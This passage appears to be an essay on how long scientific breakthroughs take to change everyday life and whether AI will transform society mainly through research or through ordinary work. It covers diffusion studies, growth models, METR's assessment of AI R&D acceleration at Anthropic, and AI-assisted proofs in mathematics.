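Researchers choose different start and end points when they measure these delays. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated how long each took to reach each country after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covered fewer countries but added newer technologies, including some for renewable energy. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, asked how long steam, electricity and computing each took to raise productivity growth substantially.

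Estimates of how long academic research takes to reach industry depend on how far back the researcher looks. In *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, Mansfield (1991) counted only research done within fifteen years of a product's launch, because older influences are hard to measure. Any average delay calculated this way must therefore be under fifteen years. In 1990, the economist James Adams compared the accumulated stock of scientific papers with productivity growth in American manufacturing industries and estimated a longer delay.

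| Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific paper | Clean-energy patent that uses it | About 5 years in the 1980s, about 8 more recently | *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* |
| Academic research | Higher productivity in industry | About 20 years | Adams |
| Invention | Arrival in a country | 45 years on average | Comin and Hobijn |
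| Invention | Arrival in a country, with newer technologies included | 41 years on average | *How do new technologies diffuse* |
| Invention | Substantial rise in productivity growth | About 140 years for steam (90 from Watt's engine), 40–50 for electricity, 40–50 for computing | Edquist and Henrekson |

The 45-year average measures the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. It leaves out the time between the underlying discovery and the invention, and the time between the technology's arrival and its use by most people there, either of which may be long. Because the average covers 166 countries, many of them poor, it is little help in estimating how soon a new product will reach a household in Chicago.

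Newer technologies arrive faster, but it is much less clear that people everywhere end up using them as fully. Suppose tractors reach one country in 1910 and another in 1940. If use then grows in the same way in both, the second country's curve of tractor use over time is the first country's curve moved thirty years to the right. If its farmers also end up with half as many tractors relative to the size of the economy, its curve is lower as well. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates these two shifts for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The original version of the study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013), found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrives, but falling further behind in how much they eventually use it. The working paper with newer technologies similarly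 estimates that developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report a more encouraging result in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. Countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Both results can be true, because a country can close part of a gap quickly and then stop. For instance, someone with a mobile phone but no data allowance has the technology but gets only some of the benefit.

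The other rows of the table don't show that breakthroughs are generally reaching people faster either. Computing took about as long as electricity to raise productivity growth, and the delay from paper to patent in clean energy has grown. A new app can reach millions of people in weeks because they already own phones. This shortens the last stage of the process, but the earlier stages can still be as slow as before.

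### How far patents are from papers

Researchers can also study the connection by following citations, since inventors cite scientific papers in their patents. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this for 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science. A patent that cites no papers, but cites another patent that does, is two steps away, and so on. They counted the steps from papers to patents in the same way.

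One study found that 61% of patents link back to at least one paper through a chain of citations, and that 80% of papers with any citations link forward to a patent. The chain was typically two to four citations long. Directly linked patents and papers tended to be more influential in their own fields.

The citation chains between research and patents are good evidence that much research is connected to practical work, but weaker evidence that it reaches ordinary life. A patent may cite a paper because the invention drew on the research, or because a lawyer or patent examiner wanted the citation. Chains of four steps can link a great many papers and patents, so a link doesn't necessarily mean a close relationship. Even a patented invention may never reach ordinary life, since most never earn their owners much.

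Thirty-nine percent of patents have no link to a paper. If the citations are a fair guide, a large part of invention happens without much help from recent science, as it did with the washing machine.

### What a breakthrough needs besides science

Germ theory went from acceptance by doctors to common practice in about 25 years, while factory electricity needed longer to show results, even though no one doubted that motors worked. The difference in what people had to replace probably explains much of this gap. A family that believed in germs could start boiling its milk the next morning with the pan and stove it already had, and nobody else had to change anything. A factory owner who believed in electricity had a building full of shafts and a steam engine that still worked, and scrapping them made no financial sense until they wore out or the savings became very large.

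Cost was part of the factory owner's problem. The price of electric power fell substantially in real terms between 1914 and 1917, and David and Wright think electrification gathered momentum only then. Large power stations could generate electricity more cheaply than a factory's own plant, but only if they had transmission lines to enough customers.

Those networks depended in turn on the law. Regional networks were hard to build while town governments regulated electricity companies. When states took over regulation, the companies largely escaped local control, and investors then put money into regional systems. The change of regulator helped make cheap power possible, although histories of technology often present regulation as an obstacle.

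Employers in electrified plants also wanted experienced workers who would stay, because breakdowns were expensive. They had more reason to seek such workers after 1914, when war and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. Real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and fewer workers left.

A breakthrough also had to fit with other inventions. Henry Ford's moving assembly line spread through American industry in the same decade, and it worked much better with electric wires powering the machines than with overhead shafts. Even when people knew that milk carried disease, they could disagree for years about whether to boil it, pasteurise it or breastfeed instead.

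So much was changing at once that it is hard to say how much of the 1920s surge in productivity was due to electricity. David and Wright's best evidence for electricity's role is how widespread the surge was. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, as one would expect if they had something in common, and industries that electrified more got more out of their buildings and machines. But David and Wright attribute the surge to electric power and the new labour market together. Ristuccia and Solomou's finding that electric power brought no general boost to productivity across five countries also suggests that electricity alone was not enough. The other countries had access to the same physics and could buy similar motors, so something else must explain the difference.

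### The breakthroughs that histories leave out

All three of these histories begin with a success, as most do, because a historian needs an existing technology to trace back to its source, as radio can be traced to Maxwell. Edquist and Henrekson acknowledge a version of this problem with general-purpose technologies, which economists tend to identify in hindsight. Mansfield's study starts from products that companies had already launched. Comin and Hobijn could measure only technologies that had spread widely enough to leave records.

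Suppose scientists have made 100 breakthroughs, and 10 of them have changed everyday life so far, after an average of 40 years. A historian who traces those 10 changes back will find a breakthrough behind each, but a forecaster assessing a new breakthrough needs to know about the other 90. The 40-year average may also be too low, because some of the 90 could still change everyday life after a century.

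The better method is to list promising discoveries when scientists announce them, then track what happens to them. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this for medicine in 2003. They found 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, that claimed a discovery could lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease. Of these discoveries, 27 had led to a published randomised trial by 2002, and 19 to a trial with a favourable result. Five had led to something licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of those extensively.

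One in 101 is a very low rate, but there are reasons not to apply it everywhere. Medical products have to pass trials that a new kind of battery does not, and twenty years is short by the standards of the table above. Scientists also describe many results as promising that no one would call breakthroughs, and the rate for discoveries that win Nobel Prizes is presumably much higher. Even so, this is one of the few studies that count the failures, and it does not support the idea that breakthroughs reliably change everyday life.

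Passing the science test is therefore a poor early sign that a technology will pass the everyday-life test. A forecaster who knows only that a breakthrough has happened can infer that something is newly possible, and can sometimes guess who will try it first, but has no good grounds for predicting when, or even whether, it will change most people's lives. They also can't infer much from a lack of results in the first twenty years, because electricity took longer than that to have much effect on factory productivity.

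Forecasters can do much better by asking what else has to happen before a breakthrough reaches ordinary life. In 1984 scientists established that a virus causes AIDS, a discovery that Mokyr compares to those of the early bacteriologists. By the following year American blood banks were testing donations for it, and anyone who wanted to avoid infection could buy condoms at a chemist's. In 1986 two physicists in Switzerland, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any material then known. They won a Nobel Prize the next year, and newspapers predicted floating trains and power lines that wasted no electricity. But these ceramics are brittle, hard to make into long wires and work only when very cold, and an engineer in 1987 could have listed most of those obstacles. Forty years later the ceramics are used mostly in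 specialised magnets and a few short stretches of cable.

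## Whether AI will change society mainly through research or through ordinary work

The leaders of the largest AI companies often say they expect AI to speed up science and engineering, and the results to change everything else. For example, if AI could work out how to make brittle superconducting ceramics into long, cheap wire, ordinary power lines might finally use them. Other people expect AI to change society mainly by doing ordinary jobs, such as answering customers, keeping accounts and driving lorries. Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI allows for both. AI that does ordinary jobs would change people's daily lives directly, whereas a discovery made by AI would still have to be tested, manufactured and made affordable to households.

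### The case for research

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the best-known version of the research case in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and repeats that definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In passages that AI for Less Suffering quotes, he asks readers to think of this AI as a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do, not just as a tool for analysing data. He expects it to speed up major discoveries at least tenfold, so that fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine would take five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", a phrase quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024).

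Amodei thinks that intelligence leaves some obstacles in place. He asks about its "marginal returns", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when cells still take days to grow and patients still have to enrol in trials. The tenfold figure is his guess for biology, and he doesn't derive it from data.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks about AI curing all diseases and "solving" energy. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that he regularly says AI will have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution. Sam Altman of OpenAI is a little more moderate. In *Three Observations*, he expects AI's effects to be uneven, with some industries changing very little, but says that its effect on scientific progress "may surpass everything else". In *The Gentle Singularity*, he says that the most significant thing about advanced AI is perhaps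 its use in AI research, and imagines doing a decade's research in a year or a month.

In 2021, Karnofsky made the idea more precise by describing a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work involved in speeding up science and technology. He argued that for most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company could make as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers could run.

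Tom Davidson examines the same possibility in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. He argues that growth has sped up greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another acceleration. He also discusses objections, including that growth of 30% a year is far higher than any yet observed.

### The arithmetic of ordinary work

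Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reached a different conclusion in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that AI used only for research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they think the same AI would be worth more doing everything else.

American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Growth in total factor productivity accounts for about 0.8 points of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes roughly 0.2 points to R&D funded by private firms. In a 2023 study, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens attributed a quarter of total factor productivity growth to public R&D, which is another 0.2 points. R&D therefore explains about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or a fifth. About half of the growth in labour productivity came from capital deepening, or more capital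 per hour worked. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

Erdil and Barnett then compare elasticities. If output has an elasticity of 0.6 with respect to labour, 1% more labour produces about 0.6% more output. For larger changes:

new output ÷ old output = (new input ÷ old input)^elasticity

They put the elasticity for labour at about 0.6 and suggest that this is around five times the elasticity for R&D, which would then be about 0.12. They also consider a higher R&D figure of 0.3, which would follow if R&D drove all growth in total factor productivity.

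| Input | Elasticity | Rise in output after one doubling | Yearly growth in output if the input grows 10% every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | 0.6 | 52% | 5.9% |
| R&D, generous estimate | 0.3 | 23% | 2.9% |
| R&D, their estimate | 0.12 | 9% | 1.1% |

A single doubling, like the invention of the light bulb, raises growth only while its benefits are spreading. A lasting rise in growth needs an input that keeps growing, as in the last column. AI might provide one, because companies can add AI workers every year by building more data centres, while the human workforce in rich countries barely grows.

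Erdil and Barnett also point out that the United States spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. They take this as a reason to expect more value from ordinary work, but it also suggests that a single AI worker would be more valuable in research. In an economy with 100 equally paid workers, five of them in R&D, adding five AI researchers would double R&D and eventually raise output by 9%. Adding five AI workers to the workforce as a whole would raise labour by 5% and output by only 3%. The gap is large, although the example somewhat overstates the benefit of research because the new researchers would also need laboratories and equipment.

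AI adds more through ordinary work than through research only when it can do a great deal of ordinary work. With 100 AI workers, the economy could double its whole workforce and raise output by 52%. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to reach that stage. They also argue that companies will use AI for ordinary work anyway, because most of the benefit of a firm's research goes to other people. That is a good prediction of what businesses will do, but it doesn't show that society gains less from research.

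### What the figure for R&D leaves out

Critics most often object that the 0.4 figure undercounts the indirect benefits of research. If a firm copies a production method developed in a rival's laboratory, its gains may appear to come from better management. Erdil and Barnett concede that such spillovers could be larger than the data suggest. But they reply that total factor productivity varies between countries and years for many reasons besides research, and that even the generous elasticity of 0.3 is only half the figure for labour.

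Part of the capital deepening is arguably due to research too, since firms buy new machines partly because better ones have become available. In the textbook model of growth, each point of total factor productivity growth eventually raises labour productivity by more than a point, because firms add capital in response. If labour's share of income is 0.6, the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.6, and R&D's contribution rises from 0.4 points to about 0.67. This increases its share of the total from about a fifth to 35%, which is still a minority.

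The two routes are also hard to separate in economic history. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines for tasks they had already automated. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, or 57% on their most cautious assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another. Most of the gain came from moving ordinary tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. This supports Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on ordinary work, but the machines improved because people kept designing better ones. The estimate also depends on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks businesses automated and when, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

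GDP is also a poor measure of what medical research is worth. A cheap pill that cures a common disease may reduce GDP at first, because patients no longer pay for years of treatment. The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that gains in life expectancy after 1970 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year to Americans, or about half of GDP. Not all of those gains came from research, but the estimate shows how much value a comparison based on output can leave out.

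This reply is strong if the question is how much good AI will do, but it is a weaker defence of research in particular, because GDP also excludes much of what AI might do outside the laboratory, such as unpaid housework.

### How bottlenecks limit both routes

More of one input helps less when another is scarce. A laboratory with a thousand brilliant researchers and one microscope will not make a thousand times as many discoveries. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. With two equally weighted inputs, *X* and *Z*, it is:

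Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose *X* is the number of AI researchers, *Z* is the computing power available for their experiments, and both start at 1. If σ is 0.7, then ρ is about −0.43. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so as *X* grows, the first term approaches zero and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^2.33, which is about 5. Adding researchers without adding computing power can therefore raise output at most about fivefold.

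| Researchers multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.7 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 2.41 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 3.72 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 5.04 | No limit | No limit |

The ceiling disappears when σ reaches 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, and output here equals √(*XZ*). Each extra researcher then adds less than the one before, but output can still rise without limit. Above 1, output can grow almost in proportion to the number of researchers once there are enough of them. An elasticity of 1 or more still doesn't guarantee explosive growth, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise faster than the number of researchers.

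Small differences in σ barely change the predicted effect of doubling the number of researchers, but they greatly change the predicted effect of a hundredfold increase. Past data can't easily settle the argument because no field has ever had a hundredfold increase in researchers with nothing else changing. Erdil and Barnett take their value of σ, 0.7, from a 2014 study of machines and workers in American manufacturing, and they admit that they know of no good estimate for AI research.

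The fivefold limit also applies only while *Z* stays the same. If companies double their computing power, the limit doubles too. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation organisation METR says in a note on AI's effect on researchers (Kwa, 2026) that computing power for AI is tripling every year. At that pace, a limit on what researchers can achieve with today's computers would not hold up AI progress for long.

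Jones and Tonetti generalize the calculation. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ were 0.5. They also consider AI that does half of all paid work, or a third of GDP, which might happen if it could do every job that a person can do on a computer. GDP would then rise by less than 20% at their preferred σ of 0.3, and more than triple at a σ of 0.75.

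Bottlenecks are therefore a problem for Erdil and Barnett as well as for Amodei. If cleaning, building and nursing hold back the rest of the economy, AI that does all office work may change total output only slightly. Estimates of AI's near-term effect on ordinary work are also modest. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points.

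### What medical scientists do all day

Erdil and Barnett also think that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. To support this, they examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, taken from O*NET, an American survey of occupations. They guessed that an AI system could do six of the 14 by abstract reasoning alone: writing papers, applying for grants, teaching, advising doctors, discussing safety standards with health departments, and standardising drug doses and manufacturing methods.

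Only the last of these was among the five most important tasks. The other four, in order of importance, were following safety procedures with toxic materials; evaluating the effects of drugs, gases and parasites; planning and directing studies; and preparing samples of tissue and cells. Erdil and Barnett argue that these four tasks require manual work, specialised equipment, coordination with other people or a grasp of very long projects. They also had an AI model, GPT-4.5, classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, with similar results.

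The list is a useful reminder that scientists do much more than sit and think. But some tasks, such as handling toxic waste safely, are essential to the job without contributing much to discovery. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, "Plan and direct studies" is classified as requiring more than abstract reasoning, though planning a study is surely one of the first parts of the job that AI could do.

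AI can speed up research without doing all of it. If an AI system chose better experiments for human technicians to carry out, a laboratory might make twice as many discoveries with the same staff. Erdil and Barnett's argument is mainly about full automation, so it has little bearing on this case.

They predict that AI will spread through the economy visibly, with disruptive waves of automation displacing workers and changing public opinion about AI well before it brings explosive growth or large gains in human lifespan. They expect research to speed up greatly only after AI has "mastered the messy and complex demands of real-world work". Even then, they think AI will help science mostly by doing ordinary tasks, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need.

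Research on AI itself could be an exception, because it doesn't need a laboratory. AI researchers are very expensive to employ, so companies have a strong incentive to automate their work. Mistakes usually do little harm, since a failed experiment wastes computing time rather than endangering a patient. Few regulations require a human to do the job. AI companies also understand this work better than any other and have years of records of how their staff did it. Mathematics doesn't need a laboratory either, and AI solved famous mathematical problems before it took over most office jobs. Erdil and Barnett's order of events is more plausible for medicine than for AI research or mathematics.

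### Whether AI research can feed on itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. The loop could in principle run on a fixed stock of computers, because more efficient software lets the same machines run more AI researchers.

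Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of their own software, which lets the same computers run twice as many of them. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the larger team finishes the second in nine months and the third in just under seven. If the intervals kept shrinking at this rate, an endless series of doublings would take four years in total, though in reality something else would run out long before the series was complete. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals lengthen from 12 months to 18 and then 27.

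Computing power for experiments is the input most likely to run short. Erdil and Barnett think a runaway loop would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but unlikely once experiments are included. Of the fields they studied, AI had the fastest growth in both experimental computing power and software progress, each increasing three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though it can't show how far clever ideas could replace them.

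In 2025 they also pointed out that programmers had been automating parts of their own work for decades without science accelerating dramatically. That argument has become much weaker, at least for AI research. Kwa examined Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI gave no help with the other half, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that each researcher now gets about 2.8 (√8) times as much done.

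Kwa also used the eightfold increase to estimate how strongly coding and other research tasks depend on each other. If research required them in fixed proportions, researchers would have had no reason to write more than about twice as much code, because the other tasks would have limited their progress. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the increase would make sense only if AI had made coding 114 times as fast and researchers now spent just 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

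The count of lines of code is the weak point, because AI often writes longer programs than people do, and researchers now ask for minor tools they would never have written by hand. After allowing for this, Kwa's central estimate of the increase in researchers' output is about 2.5 times, though he says some of his colleagues disagree. The pace of AI progress would increase less, because it also depends on computing power. By one rough formula he quotes, a 2.8-fold improvement in researchers would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.77.

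### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then had an unusual chance to look for the speed-up inside a leading AI company. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team also studied employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably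 mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that, before publication, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust some of METR's reasoning, particularly its finding that no clear bottleneck prevents further acceleration.

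Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Researchers mostly improve software, which is only one part of AI progress, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Their labour is also only one input to better software. If computing power for experiments matters equally, their effective labour must have risen by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses that it has now risen about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

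Squaring the figure assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is 1 and there is no ceiling, so the calculation can't show whether computing power will become a bottleneck. The table of elasticities gives a rough idea of which values of σ the doubling rules out. If researchers and computing power have equal weight and σ is 0.7, output can double, though it takes about 5.4 times as much research labour. If σ is 0.3, output can't double, because the ceiling is 1.35. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is exactly 2, which might just be enough, since METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI.

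In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws much the same conclusion. He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims he has seen economists make about bottlenecks, but that computing power could still limit progress a little later. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress will keep accelerating after that, and says it "still could go either way".

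METR's finding seems to be good evidence that AI can speed up one kind of research before most other jobs have changed, which counts against Erdil and Barnett's view that the speedup would be marginal. It does not refute their prediction that broad automation will come before research is fully automated, because people still do research at Anthropic.

Faster AI research also doesn't necessarily favour Amodei's picture of the future, because a better AI model can do both accounting and biology. If AI speeds up AI research, it will bring forward whichever use of AI matters more, including the ordinary automation that Erdil and Barnett expect.

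### Growth models from 2026

Charles Jones, who studies how ideas produce growth, thinks AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He also expects it to raise growth only modestly for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He attributes this to what he calls weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers, since an attacker needs to break only one link.

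Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model includes both routes. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over tasks in factories, offices and research itself. When they assume that AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at the old growth rate.

They also model an economy in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, a sign that the model no longer describes anything real. If 5% of tasks can never be automated and σ is 0.3, unlimited output from the other 95% makes the economy only about 3.6 times as large. Growth then falls back to the rate at which people improve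 at the remaining tasks, which might include calming a patient with dementia or running a kindergarten class.

Critics mostly attack the assumptions about timing and weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) sees weak links as the main reason economists forecast so much less growth than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version of the model in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to arrive earlier. Neither side has much direct evidence, since Jones and Tonetti base σ on how the economy has worked so far and their critics are predicting a kind of machine it has never had.

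In an April 2026 working paper, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek formally model when automating AI research would produce explosive growth. Their model includes feedback loops between different kinds of innovation. Better software can help engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) calls the paper's conditions for explosive growth demanding. Economists don't yet know whether the world meets such conditions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves it to future research to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when feedback from the wider economy is included.

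### Observations that would favour each side

A rise in total factor productivity would not be enough to show which side is right, because new discoveries and better-run offices can both cause one, so it would help to know which industries it began in. Growth that started in industries that do little research, such as insurance, retail and local government, would favour Erdil and Barnett, especially if employment or wages fell at the same time in the jobs AI can do. The research case would be stronger if productivity grew first in drugs, chips and materials, and ordinary workplaces changed only when the new products reached them.

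In medicine, good evidence for Amodei's prediction would be a large rise in the number of treatments that succeed in late trials while hospitals still employed about as many people in the same jobs. A long list of promising molecules would not be enough, since very few promising discoveries reach patients. A lack of new treatments in the first few years would be weak evidence either way, because trials alone can take most of a decade.

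The best test of the feedback loop would be a period in which AI companies' computing power grew more slowly, perhaps because of shortages of chips or electricity. If their models kept improving at the faster pace, clever software could evidently make up for the experiments the companies couldn't run, and σ would probably be close to 1 or higher. If progress slowed in step with computing power, then computing power would be a real bottleneck. METR's data don't provide this test, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout the period they cover.

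Revenue is the easiest evidence to observe but also the most likely to mislead. AI companies will probably earn far more from ordinary office work than from research, even if research changes society more, because customers pay for completed bookkeeping right away, while most of the value of a discovery goes to people who never paid for it.

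## What AI's record up to December 2026 shows under each test

AI's most famous achievements of 2026 were in pure mathematics. In September an AI system settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In November a mathematician working with another AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the same list and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results will hardly show up in any company's revenue, because few customers would pay for a proof in pure mathematics, but they count for much more under the science test.

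### Fluids that blow up

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must keep doing so, or whether its speed at some point could become infinite after a finite time, which is called a "blowup". Real water doesn't do this, so a blowup would show that the equations sometimes stop describing water.

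OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, using a model that the company had not released. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that they took 88 hours. In the proof, a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

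Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on similar problems, also with a lot of help from AI. They released their results at about the same time, earlier than they had planned. In a post that day, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that they had extended an approach developed by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (Tao, 2026). The approach starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The slower motion of the fluid amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, and then the approach adds a finer one. Infinitely many stages can fit into a finite time if they get shorter fast enough. For example, stages of 1 second, ½ a second, ¼ of a second and so on take two seconds in total.

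Tech Times UK reports that researchers at New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of exploiting leaked details of their research. OpenAI denies having seen the work, according to Live Science. If the accusation is true, the agents finished an attack that other people had already planned, which would make the 88 hours less impressive.

In November Alpöge and Buckmaster produced a proof of Navier-Stokes blowup with no outside force, again relying heavily on AI. With Matei Coiculescu they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks that week's results by how "digested" they were, with the Euler proof first because people could already read it and the Riemann proof last.

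### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except one and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates how many there are up to *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number, *P*(*x*), never strays far from the estimate. For every *x* above 2,657:

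|P(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x ÷ 8π

There are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is about 78,628, which is about 130 too high, and the hypothesis allows an error of up to about 550. Mathematicians had checked the hypothesis in a very large number of cases, but no amount of checking could show that it holds in every case.

Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified version of the problem. He guided Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to a similar situation in the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

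The argument is based on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier problem related to the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, which roughly means that a function equals zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it by chaining together operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X* the chain should be √*X* lifts long, so a sum over a million numbers would need a thousand lifts.

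Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the proof centres on one hard estimate. If a zero lay to the right of the line, a certain sum over the primes would have to exceed a limit somewhere in a long stretch of numbers. The estimate shows that there are stretches in which the sum never exceeds that limit, so no such zero exists. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

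Alpöge published all this as about 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code by the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Mathematicians now have better grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis than for believing most published theorems.

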